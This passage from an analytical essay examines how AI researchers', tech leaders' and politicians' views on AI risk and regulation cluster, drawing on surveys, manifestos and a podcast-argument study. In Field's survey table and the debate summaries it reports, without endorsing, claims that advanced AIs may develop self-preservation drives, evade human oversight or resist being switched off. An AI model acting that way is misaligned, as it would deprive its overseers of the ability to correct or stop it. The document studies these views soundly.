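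Experts and the public are closer on regulation. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared the American public with 425 master's students who had just completed a course in AI. The students' average support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale, but average support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. The students were more likely than the public to want regulation of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. These "experts" had closer ties to AI than the managers and professionals whom Lundgren and Tallberg called an elite, but only about one in eight worked directly on it.

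The surveys' results differ most on extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI, 3 percent named existential risk, compared with about 11 percent for malicious use, 10 percent for misuse and 9 percent for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that public debate gives extreme dangers too much prominence. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) cites an earlier survey by the group AI Impacts in which roughly 40 percent of researchers saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

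Both results could be right, because someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities of extinction and did not allow for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own question is also limited, because it records only each person's top worry.

### How closely researchers' answers are connected

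Bao's survey allows a rough estimate of constraint, which none of these percentages measures. In the spring of 2022 she contacted nearly 30,000 American researchers who had published AI papers, and 8 percent responded, which left 2,199 people to analyze. She combined four questions about risks into one index and four about benefits into another, and reported Cronbach's alpha for each. Alpha rises with the number of questions and with the average correlation between them. For four questions, the average correlation is approximately alpha / (4 − 3 × alpha). Her alphas of .77 and .81 imply average correlations of about .46 among the risk questions and .52 among the benefit questions.

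Those figures are high compared with Coppock and Green's samples of the public, which averaged .12 and .30 for questions on the same subject. But the comparison overstates the difference between the scientists and the public, because Bao used the same wording and scale for all the questions and dropped two that did not fit either index well.

The scientists' ratings of risk also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their ratings of benefit, so researchers evidently don't divide along a single scale from enthusiasm to alarm. When Bao used latent class analysis to sort the scientists into types, the largest group, 41 percent, expected both large benefits and serious harms. Another 23 percent expected mainly benefits, 21 percent expected mainly harms, and the rest had no strong leaning.

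The size of some groups depends heavily on the method. A later analysis by Bao and two coauthors, as summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, puts only 9.5 percent of the scientists in the skeptical group, less than half the earlier share. The share of scientists who saw both high risks and high benefits stayed at 41 percent, about twice the public's 21 percent.

Scientists' opinions are not more closely connected than the public's on every subject. Bao also asked whether scientists know best what is good for the public, whether they should do what they think is best, and whether they should be free to conduct research without consulting the public. Answers to these questions are usually correlated in surveys of the public, but among the AI scientists alpha was only .48, which implies an average correlation of about .24. Researchers may distinguish more clearly between being an expert and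 being entitled to decide. Converse found a similar exception on race.

Surveys can also exaggerate how much more coherent educated people's views are than the public's, when educated people fill in the questionnaire more carefully. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society, and egalitarianism, the view that there should be more equality between groups. At first the two values seemed much more strongly opposed among the master's students than among the public. When the researchers removed people who had failed simple attention checks, the public's answers looked much more like the students'.

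### Field's tool and agent worldviews

Severin Field's survey of 111 people is the closest study of how experts' beliefs about catastrophic risk relate to one another. Field emailed 1,090 people with some professional or academic experience in machine learning. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was working.

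Field based his questions on 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk. He used a language model to extract the main objections, then turned the nine most common into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

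| Statement, slightly shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
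| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

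Field then drew a network of the beliefs, joining two with a line if they had a statistically significant correlation of at least .25. He included the five statements with the strongest correlations, along with a question about how soon people wanted AGI. The beliefs formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" perspective tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective expected AIs to develop drives of their own and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

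If people can always turn a machine off, they have less reason to fear or delay it. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI. Beliefs about how the technology works thus go with preferences about what people should do with it, as one would expect of a belief system.

Field also found that people who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their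 own survival, as means to those goals. Field suggests that skepticism about catastrophic risk may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

The causation could easily run the other way. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and the safety researchers in the sample were both knowledgeable and worried. Reading about AI safety might also teach people its conclusions along with its concepts. Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned people to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but there was no clear effect.

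Field took this resistance as a sign that the worldviews were robust, but the sample was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a sizable change of opinion.

### Whether there are two camps

Field's clusters are groups of statements, not people, so the same network could appear if most researchers held moderate views and leaned slightly one way or the other. His rule for drawing lines between statements may also have made the two ends of a single scale look like separate clusters. If he kept only positive correlations, as his description implies, "catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" could never be joined, however strongly agreement with one predicted disagreement with the other.

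In Field's sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite clusters. Holding both views is reasonable, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

The correlations are also modest. If two beliefs each divide researchers in half and correlate at .25, knowing a researcher's position on one lets you guess the other correctly 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With roughly 90 people, an observed correlation of .25 is also compatible with a true value from about .05 to .43. Field left the weaker correlations out of the network, which makes the respondents' beliefs look more organized than they are.

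Only the safety researchers have a distinctive average, and there were almost certainly just seven of them. Field gives their share of the sample as 9.3 percent, and all nine of their averages are exact sevenths (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7). The industry averages are consistent with fourteen people. Even with only seven safety researchers, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 1.7-point gap between them and academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. But most of the seven came through a single fellowship for people interested in AI safety, so the average of 1.57 may describe that community better than it describes safety researchers in general. The 0.3-point gap between academics and industry staff could easily be chance.

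Academics made up two-thirds of the sample, and their average was within 0.35 points of the midpoint on six of the nine statements. An average near the midpoint can still come from two opposed groups. If half the sample had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the standard deviation would be 2. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, it was 1.19, even with the safety researchers included. The sample was therefore not split evenly between the two extremes, though there could have been a milder split between people who chose "agree" and people who chose "disagree".

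About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about AI safety were probably more likely to reply. If so, the profession is even less divided into camps than his sample. Leaders who argue in public about whether AI will destroy humanity may therefore represent the two ends of their field and leave out a large middle.

Some researchers also reject how the debate is framed. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". This view is close to that of AI ethics critics and compatible with seeing AI as a tool. None of Field's nine statements covered it, so his analysis could not have found a third cluster defined by this view.

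### Researchers' politics and values

Field didn't ask about politics, so his survey can't show whether the tool and agent perspectives divide along left-right lines. Bao measured ideology on separate five-point scales for economic and social issues. More conservative scientists saw slightly less risk in AI and slightly more benefit, with standardized coefficients between .07 and .11 in size. At the top of that range, scientists one standard deviation more conservative on social issues rated AI's risks about a tenth of a standard deviation lower, after controlling for age, field, news habits and other attitudes.

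The scientists' politics had some structure, with economic and social positions correlated at .51, but had little to do with their views of AI. Other attitudes predicted those views better. Scientists who believed that science was the best way to understand the world saw more benefit from AI (coefficient of .22), and those who followed political news closely saw more risk (.16).

Bao might have found a different link with ideology if she had surveyed other scientists or asked about other risks. Few of the scientists in her sample were conservative, which limits how much ideology could predict. On the social scale, where 3 is the middle and lower numbers are more liberal, the skeptical group averaged 1.78 and even the supportive group averaged only 2.43. But her choice of risks probably made ideology look more important. She asked about inequality, concentrated power, personal liberties and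 job losses, which people had argued about in political terms long before modern AI. The link with left and right might have been even weaker if she had asked about losing control of AI.

In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, more conservative members of the public saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of using it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. Among the scientists Bao surveyed a year later, conservatives saw more benefit. The questions and statistical models differed, so the contrast only tentatively suggests that left-right ideology does not come with a set position on AI.

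Values other than left-right ideology could still matter among both students and the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that in both groups, individualism generally went with more support for using AI, and distrust of new technology with less. The pattern for egalitarianism was less consistent. It went with more support for AI weapons among the public but less among students. The researchers suspect that the campaign against autonomous weapons had reached people in the field but not the wider public. If so, the students had learned which position on weapons went with their values, as Converse would have expected of people close to a debate. The evidence is tentative, because the sample of students was too small for the main statistical model and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

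The evidence that professional interests predict researchers' opinions better than politics does is also mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say the public worries too much about AI. Yet 43 percent of industry researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training models on people's work, close to the 47 percent among academics. The students O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed were also slightly less likely than the public to think AI recommendation systems benefit society, although these systems earn technology companies a lot of money.

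### Expecting AGI and expecting to control it

Most of the statements in Field's network concern whether people can control AI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about another technical assumption, that AGI is inevitable. In the summer of 2024, 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Five percent of them named existential risk or the problem of aligning AI with human values as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 10 percent of those who disagreed and 2 percent of those who agreed.

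The belief that AGI is coming therefore goes with both wanting to move quickly and being afraid. An accelerationist and a safety advocate can both be sure that AGI will arrive but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. A researcher who doubts that it will arrive has less reason to join either side and more reason to think that both exaggerate. Someone who expects AGI probably thinks a great deal is at stake, but may want either to speed up or to slow down. In a pooled survey, the two sides' answers could cancel each other out, as those of some of Veerman's Danish subgroups did. O'Donovan and colleagues published only group percentages, so it isn't clear how often the same researcher both wanted to move quickly and was afraid.

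Researchers' opinions about advanced AI are best described as a loose belief system of narrow range. Technical assumptions about how capable AI will become and whether people can control it connect these opinions better than left-right politics does. This is partly an inference from separate surveys, because Bao asked about politics but not about AGI or loss of control, while Field asked about AGI and control but nothing outside AI. The exact percentages will also be out of date. Field warns that progress in AI can make a survey of experts invalid within a few years, and answers about whether and when AGI will arrive are the most likely to have changed. A researcher who has changed her mind about those questions since 2024 may also have changed her mind about the risks, or she may only have moved from doubting AGI to wanting it sooner.

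## The arguments of tech leaders and advocates

Tech leaders rarely answer surveys about AI, so the main evidence of how their opinions fit together is what they write, sign and say in interviews. Campaigners leave the same kind of record. The arguments fall into recognizable camps, although writers disagree about how many there are. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes three, with motives that include fear of the far future, business revenue and national security. Gage counted six in 2026.

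### The camps in their own words

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) backs AI companies, wrote the best-known statement of the accelerationist case, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that everything good depends on growth, and that only technology can sustain it, because developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also argued that markets guide technology better than governments do, because people close to the buyer have the relevant knowledge. He concluded that society should deliberately speed up technology, above all AI, because intelligence improves everything else. He said that slowing AI would allow deaths that it could have prevented, and called this "a form of murder".

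Andreessen applied these premises to many older subjects. He argued that free markets guarantee high employment no matter what machines can do, and that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". He wanted a thousandfold increase in energy use and thought the human population could easily reach 50 billion. He blamed ideas such as existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics for demoralizing society. In Converse's terms, this is a belief system of wide range. A reader who knew only Andreessen's views on nuclear power and central planning could make a good guess at his opinion of AI regulation.

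Safety advocates have made their case in much shorter texts. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kaste notes in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. The statement has 71,390 signatures.

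The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute also lists seven former members of Congress from both parties and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

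The statement's signers gave different reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and make fortunes from advertising. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted powerful AI tools developed rapidly, as long as nobody built a machine smarter than humans. Signers had to agree on only one sentence, unlike Andreessen's readers, who have to accept or reject a whole philosophy. Bannon and Rice could both sign because the statement left out the issues they disagree about, so a signature is weak evidence of the signer's other opinions.

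AI ethics critics are concerned first with the companies that build AI. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* focuses on whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute, which researches the AI industry, objects that a few firms control most of the computing power and data, and that the trend toward ever larger models benefits those firms. These critics and safety advocates both want regulation, but Gage reports that the two camps compete for regulators' attention. Some critics have also attacked the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they trace to transhumanism and related philosophies, and the dispute has left lasting resentment.

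Populists focus on who has power over AI, and according to Gage they need no theory about what the technology will become. Left populists use familiar harms such as surveillance and job losses to recruit people to a larger campaign against concentrated wealth. Many want a moratorium on new data centers, and some favor a "token tax" to get AI companies to negotiate. On the right, Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technologists rule everyone else. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties worry about a few companies holding so much capital, information and political influence.

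The arguments of ethics critics and left populists overlap. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* advises campaigners to make AI a fight about power and to show how the industry works against ordinary people's interests, advice that any left populist could endorse.

The camps also mean different things by "safety", so two leaders who both say they support AI safety may agree on very little. According to Gage, safety advocates use the word to mean preventing extinction, ethics critics use it to mean preventing discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters use it to mean protecting children. Accelerationists often take it to mean large companies using regulation to shut out competitors.

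### Which positions go together

The table compares the camps on five issues. Italics mark positions inferred from a camp's beliefs, and a dash means the issue does little to define the camp. Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the system.

| Camp | Binding tests for frontier models | Federal preemption | Open release of weights | Competition with China | Data centers |
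|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Against | For | For | Build faster; divided on selling chips | Build many more |
| Safety advocates | For | *Mostly against* | *Against for the most capable models* | *Agree on limits with rivals* | – |
| AI ethics critics | *For, but too narrow* | Against | *Not enough to reduce companies' power* | – | *Skeptical* |
| Left populists | *For, but antitrust action comes first* | Against | Public ownership and access | – | Pause construction |
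| Right populists | Want safeguards, especially for children | Against | – | – | Restrict construction |

Some of these positions go together because they follow from the same belief. An accelerationist who believes that delay leads to deaths has the same reason to oppose compulsory tests that hold up a model as to oppose a moratorium on building the data centers that run it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, it makes sense to demand proof of safety before anyone builds one and to oppose publishing its weights, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

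Every other camp in the table opposes the accelerationists on federal preemption of state AI laws, yet this issue has the weakest logical connection to anyone's premises. Andreessen distrusts central planners and praises "local knowledge", which might seem to favor letting fifty states experiment. Accelerationists can answer that a national law overriding state rules would leave less regulation overall, but that depends on what the law contains. If Congress were about to pass strict rules, the same premises would favor leaving AI to the more permissive states.

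Circumstances also unite the opponents of preemption. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, point out that consumer groups and others worried about AI's harms had spent years pushing for state laws when, in December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold money from them. State laws were the main rules these groups had to defend. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes how odd it is that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. The partnership might not survive a federal law with strong safety tests. A safety advocate could reasonably accept preemption in exchange for such a law, while a populist mainly concerned about corporate power might see the law as a favor to the largest companies.

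Even people who share a goal on China disagree about policy. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips, and many conservatives agreed that this was how to win the AI race. Leicht notes in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the same phrase when he reversed the policy. Publishing a model's weights raises a similar problem for accelerationists, because it helps small American companies compete with large ones but also gives the model to Chinese laboratories.

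Populists have clear positions on data centers and preemption but not on open release or exports to China. One explanation is that they often judge a policy by whether it helps the AI companies. They can apply this rule only when the companies mostly agree, as they do about wanting more data centers. A rule this simple can make a person's opinions consistent, as Converse argued about attitudes toward visible groups.

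### What opponents disagree about

The table shows what each camp wants. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where their reasoning diverges, using interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman talks with scientists, technologists and business leaders, typically for two or three hours. The study covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

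They first had language models summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, then separately broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them. The two models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises the guest seemed to assume but hadn't stated. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two results and produced a final version. This yielded 1,943 conclusions, typically with five premises each.

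Yann LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. He forecast that everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tried to manipulate them, and argued that the assistant would block such attacks much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more, and a fatal mistake would leave no second chance. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from failures.

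Koçak and colleagues next paired every optimistic conclusion on a subject with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 37 percent of those on employment and 26 percent of those on AI's effects on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about jobs often make compatible claims, since AI could create new occupations and still widen inequality. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but only Dalio thought the consequences called for urgent action.

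For each contradictory pair, the models identified the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were settled. Guests talk a lot about facts, so most disagreements could be factual simply because there are more facts to dispute. To account for this, the table compares each type's share of the premises with its share of the root disagreements. Definitions make up the small remainder.

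| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Employment: share of premises | Employment: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk, and more than four-fifths of those about employment, concern causes or forecasts. Pessimists about existential risk mostly argued that a system could acquire harmful goals or outpace human oversight. Optimists answered that there was no credible route to superintelligence soon, or that engineers design AI and so need not give it the drives that evolution gave animals. Field found a similar division between researchers who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an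 uncontrollable agent. Values mattered more in arguments about relationships, though there were too few conclusions on that subject to be sure of the difference. For example, the psychological benefits of an AI companion may not settle whether it is a real companion.

In an earlier project, which Koçak and colleagues cite in support of their findings, opposing experts discussed AI risk for months. The organizers also found that the experts differed mainly in their forecasts and causal models. New evidence ought to narrow such disagreements, but the project suggests that this is difficult, since the experts' views hardly converged. People may choose between uncertain forecasts partly according to their general trust in technology or institutions, and an argument about forecasts would not reveal that.

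### What one podcast can show

The contradiction rates compare different people's conclusions on one subject, so they do not measure constraint, which would require comparing one person's conclusions on several subjects. Researchers could use the transcripts to test constraint by checking whether guests who fear extinction also expect mass unemployment. Koçak and colleagues dropped 40 pairs on existential risk because the same guest had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion, which hints that people's views are mixed.

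Fridman's guests do not represent everyone who argues about AI. A program on science and technology is likely to feature people who make causal arguments and unlikely to feature union organizers or people fighting data centers. A similar analysis of town meetings or congressional hearings might find far more conflict over values. AI also changed a lot over the eight years the interviews cover. Altman appeared more than 300 episodes after Dalio, so part of their disagreement may come from what each could have known at the time. The claim that nobody knew a route to superintelligence was much easier to defend in 2018 than in 2026.

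Errors by the language models may also have affected the result, though they are probably not the largest problem. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 reasoning chains and found no invented content. But they checked how the models extracted the arguments, which is easier than deciding whether two arguments conflict. The models also had to infer about 43 percent of the value judgments because speakers did not state them. The result is more trustworthy as a comparison between subjects, which all went through the same process, than as an exact measure of how much values matter.

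### The politics of technology founders

Before AI became a major political issue, technology founders already held a combination of views that matched neither party. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of entrepreneurs found through Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra said the founders supported redistributing income to pay for health care, education and fighting poverty, but were as conservative as Republicans on regulation.

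If these two opinions usually go together among founders, their views show constraint, but not along the usual left-right lines. Andreessen's manifesto fits this pattern only in part. He saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, but he rejected basic income, one obvious way to share the gains from AI.

The survey is now old, and it covered technology entrepreneurs in general rather than the leaders of AI companies. It also didn't establish what founders would do about parties that offered only half of what they wanted. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, in which one of the researchers discusses the survey, describes how founders could either try to change their party from within or leave it.

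Pro-AI founders seem to be found in both parties. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders (2026) places Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among pro-AI Republicans, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman among pro-AI Democrats. Andreessen had called his attempts to deal with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying". These few famous examples don't show how founders as a group have moved politically since 2017.

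### The split on the right

Andreessen called techno-optimism a "material philosophy" and said its followers were not necessarily left-wing or right-wing. But he praises the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, and condemns socialism and central planning. Whether a person is an accelerationist should therefore help predict their views on business regulation. It should help less with their views on immigration or religion, because many conservatives share Andreessen's view of markets but not the universalism of his manifesto, in which he welcomes talent from all over the world and says technology is indifferent to race, faith and sexuality.

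The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides American conservatives into three groups. Skeptics, who are often religious or populist, worry about workers, families, local communities and the power of a small elite. They include Senator Josh Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. Techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen want rapid development, federal preemption and few restrictions. They are the smallest group but have had the most influence on the Trump administration. The largest group, which includes most elected Republicans, is generally pro-business and has no strong convictions about AI. Its members usually side with the techno-optimists but will make minor concessions, such as requiring data centers to pay more for power.

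The skeptics draw on Christian social thought and on memories of the factory closures that followed globalization. These ideas lead readily to limits on children's use of chatbots but offer less guidance on how to help displaced workers. The American Conservative observes that any Republican is likely to feel uncomfortable with the latter subject.

Some of the conflict on the right is about values as well as forecasts. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now works at OpenAI, wrote that AI was a train that could lay its own tracks, and that the future felt exciting though harder to predict than ever. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, compared unconstrained AI to a runaway train and said that even its builders didn't know where it was going. Both men expect rapid and unpredictable change, but Ball welcomes it, while Littlejohn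 puts more weight on harm to children, workers and communities. This is only one pair of quotations, but this kind of disagreement might not come up on a podcast with mostly technical guests.

The split has reached conservative activists. AI's side lost a debate in Dallas in September 2026, and *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) described the technology as dividing the right. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Humans First, a group led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, has organized protests against data centers and wants an "America First" AI policy. The group's spokesman stressed his loyalty to Trump, but people familiar with the administration said the group had no influence there. Conservative outlets have disowned it, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. Accusations like these are one way leaders pressure followers to adopt a whole set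 of positions. If opposing data centers comes to seem disloyal, some conservatives may drop the position, or at least stop defending it in public.

Democrats are divided too. Axios reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on data centers, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez wanted three years. In Congress, the progressive leader Greg Casar is looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

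Saunders, a political scientist, concludes that AI splits each party's elites into supporters and opponents. He warns that opponents on the left and right sound more alike than they are. For example, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, tried to stop technology companies from buying their rivals, while Hawley, on the right, has concentrated on banning TikTok and changing the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

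The left-right divide describes some camps much better than others. AI ethics critics share the left's concern with corporate power and discrimination, while accelerationists share the right's dislike of regulation. Populists come from both sides, and the main safety statements are too narrow to place on the left or right. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier thought that Trump's order against state AI laws had clarified where each party's factions stood. Five months later, Axios advised readers not to expect clear-cut Republican and Democratic platforms on AI before the elections.

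### People who don't fit the camps

Saunders' division into supporters and opponents of AI does not easily fit people who want both the technology and strict rules for it. He counts Alex Bores as a pro-AI Democrat, partly because Bores proposed paying the public an AI dividend. But Bores also wrote New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most powerful models, and safety advocates were the main outside supporters of his congressional campaign. Saunders also groups Musk with accelerationist investors, although Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026.

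Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems, and warns of their dangers. Gage reports that safety advocates disagree about whether this makes the company a hypocrite or their best hope. Purists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to shut down all development of such systems. Amodei and Yudkowsky can agree on how dangerous AI may become but disagree about whether a careful company makes the outcome better or worse.

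Chip exports divide accelerationists from people who are otherwise close to them. The American Conservative reports that Sacks and Jensen Huang of Nvidia favor selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks that are friendly to AI, oppose it. Skeptics and techno-optimists are also each split over whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

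Organizations can be as hard to classify as people. The American Conservative describes Littlejohn's Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative group whose adviser warns of a runaway train. Gage calls it pro-AI and lists it among the accelerationists' allies. The group may want to protect children from chatbots but otherwise favor the industry, or it may be telling different audiences different things. In either case, one of these descriptions alone would be a poor guide to the group's other positions.

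The camps may still be real despite such cases, since constraint is a matter of degree, even among Converse's congressional candidates. But nobody has counted how many tech leaders hold all the positions in any row of the table. Lists of camps feature people who fit them, so these lists tend to make each camp's positions look more closely linked than they are.

### Selection and self-interest

Public argument may attract people with extreme views and leave out those with mixed ones. Suppose that 10 people in a profession of 100 firmly believe that AI could cause extinction and that the law should require safety tests, while another 10 firmly reject both ideas. Among the other 80, opinions on the two questions are unrelated, with 20 people holding each of the four combinations. Across the whole profession, the two opinions correlate at .20. If only the 20 people with firm views write essays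 and give interviews, the correlation in the public record will be 1.

There are signs of this kind of selection. Only 16 of the 209 podcast conclusions about existential risk (about 8 percent) were neutral, compared with 34 percent of those about relationships. Most of the academics Field surveyed seem to have held less extreme views on catastrophic risk. The American Conservative describes the largest group of conservatives as the one with the least conviction about AI. Such people have little reason to write manifestos, and producers have little incentive to interview them. The public debate is therefore good evidence of what the most committed people think, but it exaggerates how neatly a whole profession or party divides.

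The self-interest objection is that a leader's positions go together because they are good for the leader's business. Huang's company sells the chips he wants to export. Andreessen's firm invests in companies that regulation could slow down. Safety rules can also benefit a large laboratory, as critics of the call for common standards suspected. On this view, leaders adopt a philosophy afterwards to make their commercial preferences sound principled.

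Self-interest clearly explains part of the pattern, especially on narrow questions such as chip sales. It is less able to explain opinions that could cost people money. In 2017, technology founders supported redistribution, which they would help pay for as rich people. David Broockman accepted that self-interest explained some of their politics, but his team concluded that their opinions also came partly from distinctive underlying values. Employees of leading AI companies signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, although several of those companies are trying to build it. Interests can also divide people on the same side. Gage finds that building unions, which want the construction jobs that data centers bring, resist the moratorium that other critics of the industry support.

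Self-interest and ideology can both shape the same person's views, as Converse's account of social position implies. An accelerationist investor may have adopted his views because they suited his business and now believe them sincerely. The two explanations predict different results when someone's interests change. If business interests explain why an executive's views go together, she should change her mind about exports and testing when she moves from a chip company to a safety-minded laboratory, even if her forecasts stay the same. If her forecasts explain it, her policy views should change only when her forecasts do. Some of Fridman's guests returned to the program over its eight years, so researchers could use the same transcripts to check whether their arguments changed with their jobs.

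## The views and votes of legislators and officials

Converse's elite sample consisted of candidates for Congress, so legislators offer the closest test of his theory. If he was right, they should connect AI to their existing positions on business, taxes and policing, and their party should predict their views on AI. Surveys from 2021 to 2023 broadly support this for politicians' views on AI policy, but not for their views on how dangerous AI is. Votes in Congress since then are harder to interpret because members were often voting on something besides AI.

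### State legislators before ChatGPT

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Staff may have written some of the answers, and offices with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply. About 84 respondents were Republicans and 43 were Democrats, so gaps between the parties of up to about 18 points could be due to chance.

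The table lists some of the answers, along with gamma, the coefficient Converse used, calculated from the two percentages.

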